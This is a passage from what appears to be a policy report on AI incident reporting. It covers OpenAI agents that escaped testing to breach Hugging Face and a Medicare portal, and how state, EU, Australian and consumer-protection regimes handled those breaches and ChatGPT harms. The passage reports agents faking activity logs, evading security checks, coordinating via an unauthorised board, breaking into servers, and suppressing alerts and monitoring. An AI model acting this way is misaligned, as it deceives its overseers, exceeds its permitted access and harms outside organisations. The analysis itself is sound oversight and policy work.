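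The outside researchers came from METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their 91-page analysis covers only a short period, at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives them as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the analysis leaves out what OpenAI's staff saw in May.

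The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. OpenAI admits in its own report that it missed warning signs or failed to act on them, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. But no outsider with access to the company's records has published a judgment on who at OpenAI knew what, and when, which a public body with the power to demand documents could have asked.

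In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said that it was working with Hugging Face, had told a software supplier about security flaws in the supplier's product, and was notifying the owners of other online services where agents had used people's accounts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Some officials therefore knew about the intrusion, but OpenAI chose which authorities to tell. It does not appear to have named them or said when it contacted them.

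### California's law, clause by clause

Of the three American state laws, only SB 53, which sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), was in force in July. It covers unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably qualifies. Whether OpenAI owed Cal OES a report then depends on whether the events fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full.

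The clauses on model weights and loss of control both require death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so neither applied, even though OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense and the agents gained administrator access to part of its research systems.

The clause on catastrophic risk covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The agents' conduct is on the statute's list of dangerous behaviour twice, as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and as evasion of the developer's control. Stolen code could count towards the damage, since the statute includes intangible property. But nobody has reported harm anywhere near the statute's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The clause does not repeat those figures, so a lawyer could argue that it requires only some harm from such a risk, but that seems a stretch, because a catastrophic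 risk has hardly materialised if no catastrophe occurred.

#### The deception clause

The remaining clause requires no harm at all, and here the case for a report is respectable. It sets three conditions.

The incidents probably met the requirement that a frontier model use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Mission Local, citing METR's findings, reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The Next Web reports that they evaded automated security checks at both companies.

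The deception must also have occurred outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to get round its controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking of practice software. KQED read the exception more broadly, as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, and Mission Local similarly described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to defeat security and that only their target was wrong. That argument would be harder to make about the messages agents exchanged in May, because those agents were in training.

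Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute doesn't say how much is material. OpenAI called the intrusion an unprecedented cyber incident and later a "warning shot" for the world. But the agents broke in to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI restricted access to the research model afterwards. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the risk of catastrophe was no higher, or that agents able to hide from their developer while breaking into 41 servers might one day do the same to a power grid.

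If the clause did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to Cal OES was due by 4 August.

#### What the state and the law's author said

Cal OES decided that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion to it. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

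That is true, but it does not answer the argument about deception. Snow also spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so he may not have known how far the agents had gone to hide their activity. Cal OES does not appear to have explained its reasoning or announced that it revisited the question.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If a year passed with no reports, outsiders could not tell whether companies had no reportable incidents or had privately decided that their incidents did not qualify.

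State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong, though he did not consider the work finished. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that the Governor vetoed, would have covered the intrusion because it had several grounds for requiring a report. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending the bill, but its text partly supports his claim. SB 1047 would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about certain safety incidents, including a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether it had to report under that bill too.

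### The same facts under other laws

New York and Illinois chose different receivers than California did, but it is unclear whether either state would have received a report even if its law had been in force.

| | Receiver | In force in July 2026? | Certain | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | No, starts 1 January 2027 | The clauses on weights and loss of control fail because nobody was hurt | Whether the deception clause applies, and whether the law reaches the research model |
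| Illinois | The emergency agency and the Attorney General | No, starts 1 January 2027 | The same two clauses fail | Whether the deception clause applies |
| EU | The AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | OpenAI never put the research model on the market | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's part was a serious incident |

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If a San Francisco company ran an internal model on servers in Texas and the model attacked a company with offices in Manhattan, the San Francisco company could argue that the Act did not cover the model.

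Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July, the same week the agents were preparing the intrusion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. If the law had applied, and OpenAI had accepted that the incident met the deception clause, two offices would have been entitled to a report. But the text the Illinois General Assembly passed also leaves "materially" undefined, and a second receiver doesn't help if the company decides that an incident is not reportable.

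Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but The Next Web points out that the duty begins once a model is on the market. The research model was never on the market. OpenAI called only that model "pre-release", so GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably on the market, and a report could have been due for its part in the intrusion.

That part would still have to be a serious incident. Nobody died and no infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption. Property damage is possible, and so is a breach of data protection law if the private data included personal information. Such a breach would count only if the law protects fundamental rights. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, think this test is hard for developers to use, because a developer would first have to list every relevant obligation and work out what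 a breach of each looks like in its own data.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice more clearly supports reporting, since it gives developers five days to notify the AI Office of a serious cybersecurity breach. Bastians and Herbosch also argue that the intrusion was reportable under the Act. The best reading is probably that OpenAI should have told the AI Office about GPT-5.6 Sol but could have left out most of what happened, because another model did it.

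### The Medicare portal

The government agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after finding out.

Several Australian bodies take reports of something similar, but their rules mostly bind the organisation that suffered the intrusion.

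| Australian body | What it takes reports of | Did OpenAI have to tell it? |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the privacy regulator | Data breaches likely to cause serious harm | Probably not, because the duty falls on whoever holds the data |
| Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | Cyber incidents at government agencies and critical infrastructure | No, because the duty falls on the affected organisation |
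| Australian Federal Police | Crimes, including computer offences | No general duty to report |
| AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 | No compulsory incident reports | No |

The reporting duties therefore fell on Services Australia, but OpenAI had the information. If nobody at the agency noticed the access in June, it had nothing to report until OpenAI got in touch. Australian privacy law gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and that period would have begun in September. Even then, Services Australia would have to tell the privacy regulator only if the files contained personal information and the access was likely to cause serious harm.

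A privacy regulator would have been a reasonable receiver if the files described patients. The Australian Signals Directorate would have been better able to find out whether the agent had visited other government sites. Neither could have learned from the portal's records why the agent went there, because only OpenAI had the agent's instructions and activity logs.

California's SB 53 would not have helped much. It applies to OpenAI's models wherever they cause harm, but opening files does not injure anyone, and the deception clause would apply only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI.

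Requiring the company that runs an agent to report incidents would have closed most of this gap. The requirement could have produced a report in August, though not in June, because OpenAI did not yet know.

### Three ways an incident escapes

The intrusions went unreported, or might have, for reasons that call for different remedies. The harm can fall below the legal threshold for reporting, the law can exempt the activity, or there may be no public body with a mandate to receive the report.

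#### The harm is below the threshold

An AI system had carried out a cyberattack outside anyone's control, which is what lawmakers had worried about. But OpenAI could decide that it owed California no report, mainly because three of the four clauses defining a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophe.

Gomez and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared SB 53 with the EU's rules. Both mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, even when the developer can see the dangerous event but not its consequences. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met their proposed test, which calls for immediate escalation of three kinds of event: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights,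 and loss of the developer's control.

They tried their test on ten incidents. It escalated five to international attention, produced a lesser alert for two and discarded three. The exercise shows how the test works more than how accurate it is, because the people who designed the test also picked and scored the incidents. But it shows that a law can put questions about the event before questions about the damage.

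Lower thresholds could burden a receiver that has few staff with reports of minor errors. SB 53's figures are at least clear, while a rule about "loss of control" would need a definition that separates an agent attacking another company from one that opens the wrong folder.

#### The law exempts the activity

The EU's exclusion of models that have not reached the market is the clearest case. OpenAI's research model was dangerous to outsiders before it was sold, because it could reach them over the internet. The exclusion makes sense for consumer products, since a faulty oven in a laboratory endangers only the laboratory.

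SB 53's exemption for evaluations is much narrower than people have assumed, and it does not cover tests in general. Its purpose is good, since a developer testing whether its model will deceive it should not have to report each deception to the state. But a company that read the exemption broadly could treat an escape from any test as exempt, and tests are where developers tend to run models with their safeguards switched off.

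The EU could make a simple change to its exemption, keeping it for experiments that stay inside the developer's own systems and requiring a report when a model gets out of those systems.

#### No body has a mandate

Australia had not told AI developers to report events like the Medicare case to anyone, so the case was not left out because of a reporting threshold or a legal exemption.

Another example is slow psychological harm from chatbots. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm can't be dated to a particular day, and neither California's emergency office nor a medical regulator would usually have a mandate to take a report of it. The chatbot doesn't cause all of those users' problems, and no single conversation would show whether it caused a particular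 one.

Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm the way banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises an alarm when losses rise above an agreed level. A chatbot company could report the rate at which users show signs of crisis and explain any unusual increase. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure overlapping but different things.

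Someone would also have to receive the figures. California has made a small start by requiring operators of companion chatbots to report yearly to its Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The reports will include how often the operator referred users to crisis services, which is useful but will provide little information about delusions or dependence.

### Changing what companies report, but not who hears

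On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state bodies, Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency, to submit recommendations by 16 November for changing the law. He asked how the state could extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent intrusions, according to CalMatters. He did not ask in the order whether another body should receive the reports. He probably expected Cal OES to remain the receiver, since he had given it a part in the work.

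A panel of four experts recommended that more kinds of AI incidents be reported to government agencies, and that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents be cut from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel would also let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and require developers to show that they can shut their models down. CalMatters doesn't mention any change to which agency receives the reports.

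The shorter deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report due within 48 hours could have arrived as late as 22 July, the day after the public announcement. The wider definition matters more. If it had covered agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI would have owed California a report around the end of May, roughly six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Cal OES staff could then have asked what OpenAI was doing about it, but without the shutdown power they could not have ordered the company to act.

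That power could change who needs the reports, even if the receiver stays the same. Whoever decides on a shutdown must judge within hours whether a developer's containment has worked. If legislators gave the decision to a body other than Cal OES, they would have to have the reports sent to that body directly or require Cal OES to forward them at once. If they gave it to Cal OES, the office would need engineers able to challenge the assessments of OpenAI's engineers.

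OpenAI has also asked for a stronger SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, and might fit the Medicare one if the agent bypassed a security control. But the wording Engadget quotes would require companies to monitor, not to tell the state what they find. It would not change which body receives reports, and it would not cover an agent that deceives its developer without approaching another organisation's systems.

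Other proposals would rely less on a government receiver. On 4 September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent third parties checking compliance (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They presented it as a stopgap, saying technology was moving faster than governments could. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would let outside researchers check a company's account, though someone would first have to remove anything that taught readers how to repeat the attack.

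None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. California's legislators could introduce new bills only when they returned on 7 December, and the panel's report was meant to give them a starting point. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiener won his election and is leaving for Congress, so whoever takes over the subject in Sacramento will have to decide whether the two positions proposed for Cal OES are enough staff to read a wider set of reports, or the reports should go to someone else.

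## Attorneys general and consumer protection agencies

California's emergency office decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway and sued the company in November 2026. He did not need an incident report, because attorneys general and consumer protection agencies can act on whatever they learn from complaints, news stories or other people's lawsuits. They can also demand documents and ask a judge to order a company to change its behavior. But they usually start work after the harm has happened, and complaints may not reach them. When auditors phoned New York City's helpline with test complaints about hiring algorithms, most of the calls never reached the agency responsible.

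### Broad laws and many sources

American consumer protection law rests mainly on briefly worded bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban, and state attorneys general enforce similar state bans. Under the federal law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

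Neither test depends on the technology. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers, knowing that it sometimes encourages them to hurt themselves, may be deceiving their parents. If the company makes no claim about safety, selling the chatbot could still be unfair. An American attorney general could therefore investigate a death like the Belgian man's, whereas Britain probably had no regulator responsible for such a case.

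Anyone can report an incident to these offices. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, his office asked people with relevant information to submit it through its public reporting page (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). People also use that page to report misleading advertising by other businesses, such as a dental chain. Employees of AI developers can also report to the Attorney General under SB 53's whistleblower rules.

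An investigation often begins with a subpoena for documents. If the company refuses, the enforcer can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. After investigating, the enforcer can sue for financial penalties and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Many cases end in a settlement, in which the company agrees to changes without a trial.

Cal OES can do almost none of this.

| | Cal OES, under SB 53 | California Attorney General |
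|---|---|---|
| Where information comes from | Reports from developers and the public | Complaints, employees, news, lawsuits and its own investigations |
| Can it demand documents? | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| Can it change what a company does? | No | Yes, if a judge agrees or the company settles |
| Can it seek a penalty? | No | Yes, in court |
| Must it look at every incident? | It must review every developer's report | No, it chooses its cases |

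The last row shows the main advantage of a dedicated receiver. An attorney general who is busy with a fraud case can ignore an AI incident without ever having to disclose that the office had heard about it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

#### From a letter to a lawsuit

Attorneys general responded within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By 4 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI in a letter to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter does not compel a company to hand anything over, but it makes deleting records much riskier, because a judge may treat the deletion as an attempt to hide evidence.

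California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He also told a conference that month that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On 30 September he announced a subpoena to OpenAI. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents involving the company. OpenAI said it looked forward to giving the office information.

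He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has yet ruled on any of his allegations.

#### Unfair competition and public nuisance

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two laws in its heading, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing the models' safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. If so, the assurances may have misled customers.

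After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. So the dispute is likely to be over what OpenAI had promised and whether falling short of it was illegal. A developer that had said nothing about its testing would be harder to sue for deception, although the state could still call the testing unfair.

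The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine for conduct that harms a whole community, such as fouling a town's water. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the argument that unsafe testing exposes businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. But the agents broke into a limited number of systems, so most people have lost nothing so far. OpenAI could argue that a risk of future attacks on everybody else is not yet a nuisance, and the state's best reply is probably that the attacks kept happening.

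The complaint's heading does not list SB 53. Bonta therefore did not need to overturn Cal OES's view that the intrusion fell below that law's threshold, or to show that anyone had died or been injured.

#### "Over 80 times"

OpenAI allegedly told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, the state claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

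The number comes from the state's account of what OpenAI said, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Losing control could mean anything from an agent opening a website it should have avoided to one breaking into another company's servers. Without a definition and a list of the incidents, outsiders can't tell how many were dangerous.

The state says it has no such list either. It alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered the office's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. So by November, California had not obtained the logs that an investigator would want, despite its power to demand documents. The lawsuit may help, because each side in a civil case can demand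 documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge settles disputes about what is relevant.

OpenAI disputes that it is unwilling to cooperate. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists steps the company has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

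He has a point about the other laboratories, since Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they should not have. That does not make OpenAI's testing lawful, but a judgment against OpenAI alone would not directly change how its competitors test their systems.

#### What the state wants

California wants an order that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants the company to return any money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. (NPR reports that the state is seeking damages, which the complaint's title does not mention.)

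The penalties could be small. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one.

An injunction would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size. A judge could order the company to monitor every test as it runs, or to keep agents off the internet unless a named person has approved the connection. But a judge who knows little about AI would have to hear the two sides' experts disagree and then decide which precautions are good enough.

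### The suits over ChatGPT

Other states have used the same kinds of law against different harms. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, coaches people to harm themselves and helps some plan violence, including mass shootings. The states argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the technology newsletter Platformer.

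Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, the first state to do so. Its complaint has ten counts, names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI ignored repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built age-specific protections that many competing products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls.

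The eight states claim both deception and public nuisance, as California does, and they want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) adds that some want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. They also ask the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. A state judge might well accept that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice but doubt that consumer law lets the court decide how a company develops future models.

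Similar cases have worked against social media companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight sued OpenAI in October. All eight except Arizona's are Republicans, so politics may have influenced who joined. The eight courts could also reach different conclusions about the same product.

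#### How the states found out

The families of people who had died knew about the incidents before the attorneys general did. The October complaints refer to wrongful-death cases that families had already brought against OpenAI, and to cyber incidents in the news. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office says that it knows of OpenAI's public statements directly and bases everything else on "information and belief", after its own investigation. That is ordinary legal wording, but it also describes the office's position fairly well, because the office could read OpenAI's public statements but OpenAI held the conversations.

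Bonta heard about chatbot harms in much the same way in 2025, when parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide. He and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, met the company's lawyers and wrote to the company about its products and children. The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI* notes that Bonta's office was already looking into the company's restructuring, which presumably gave OpenAI another reason to listen. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta said he was "encouraged" after talking to Altman that September. An attorney general can sometimes get changes with a meeting, because the company knows that legal action could follow.

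Lawsuits by families are a poor way for officials to detect a pattern of harm. A family has to find the conversations with the AI, connect them with the death, and be willing and able to sue. Officials don't learn about cases in which the person survives the crisis or the relatives never open the chat history.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can ask a whole industry questions without accusing anyone. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, and what they do to limit harm to children and teenagers. The orders came about two weeks after parents in California sued OpenAI and a month after Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for chatbots that talk to children.

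Companies must answer these FTC orders, and the questions can cover problems that have not yet hurt anyone. This makes the inquiry the closest thing to mandatory reporting on chatbots in American consumer protection. However, it collects information only once, when the FTC decides to ask. A company that discovers a new problem after sending its answers does not have to update them.

The FTC's 2026 probe is wider and less well understood. An official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The FTC does not appear to have said why it opened the probe.

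The FTC is weaker than a state attorney general in one respect, because it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order against the company first and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order, whereas California can ask for penalties in its first case. A Supreme Court ruling in 2021 also made it harder for the FTC to recover money for customers.

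None of these actions is known to have started with a report that a company was legally obliged to file.

| Action | Date | How officials apparently learned of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| California and Delaware write to OpenAI | September 2025 | A family's lawsuit and news reports |
| FTC questions seven chatbot companies | September 2025 | Probably lawsuits and news reports |
| Florida sues OpenAI | June 2026 | OpenAI's public statements and the state's own investigation |
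| FTC investigates AI developers | Under way by September 2026 | Not public |
| Eight states sue OpenAI | October 2026 | Families' lawsuits and reported cyber incidents, among other sources |
| California sues OpenAI | November 2026 | Public disclosures, outside research and its own investigation |

### Complaints that never arrived in New York City

Officials learn about the most dramatic cases through press coverage and wrongful-death suits. For less visible harms, they depend on ordinary people complaining to the right office, and a New York audit measured how often that worked.

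New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it is using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

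The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. As part of the audit, staff called 311, the city's general helpline, with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected and never reached the department.

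RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the auditors made 12 calls. Three reached the right department, and eight ended up with the state labour department. In the remaining call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer.

Twelve calls is a small sample, so even if they were typical of all such calls, the true share of misrouted complaints could plausibly be between about 43% and 95%. Even 43% would be bad for a department that depends on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's website also gave no clear instructions for complaining about a hiring tool, and that the city's system did not record most of the test calls as complaints about such a tool.

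The department received two complaints in two years, according to RiskTemplate, and had already told the City Council that it was not getting a significant number. Given the test calls, it is at least as likely that the city lost track of complaints, or that people didn't know they had anything to complain about, as that employers were obeying the law. A journalist who studies hiring software told Columbia News Service (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*) that rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination.

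Any complaints that did arrive would have gone to an agency with little AI expertise. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had described itself, in testimony on another bill, as "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence". It had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. The department did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations, although that office had experts who could have helped.

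The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included clearer instructions, better training and regular use of the technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint.

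Test calls take little effort, and other governments could copy them. For example, a state auditor could submit a dummy incident to California's AI portal late on a Saturday and time how long it takes to get a reply from someone who understands the incident. That response time would give the public a better measure of the system than the number of reports it receives.

### Acting late, and with borrowed expertise

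Consumer laws allow an enforcer to act before anyone is harmed, because a practice can be unfair if it is merely likely to hurt people. But officials first have to find out about the practice and then build a case. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. That is fast for a lawsuit of this size, but too slow to help a company whose servers an agent is already attacking.

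A large legal office does have staff to spare. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight of Bonta's lawyers besides Bonta himself, compared with two posts proposed for Cal OES's AI work, though the lawyers presumably have other cases. Such offices tend to lack engineers. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), which announced that Pennsylvania was joining the 15-state coalition, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI says it never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack. The announcement may just be loosely worded, but whether the model was released could decide which laws apply.

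California's case relies on other people's technical work, including OpenAI's own reports. This is sensible, but it makes the state's evidence strongest on issues that the company or outside researchers have already examined. Attorneys general seem to recognise the limits of general laws. CBS News reports that Bonta joined a bipartisan group of them in September in asking Congress to regulate the developers of large AI models.

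The effect on companies' candour is harder to judge. In the complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings helps the state sue.

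Yet OpenAI made the October disclosure after receiving the preservation letter and the subpoena, when it must have known that the state would read it. The company was apparently still willing to publish findings it chose. If the state's account is right, it was much less willing to hand over the full list of incidents, so a reporting law would have to compel companies to provide that list.
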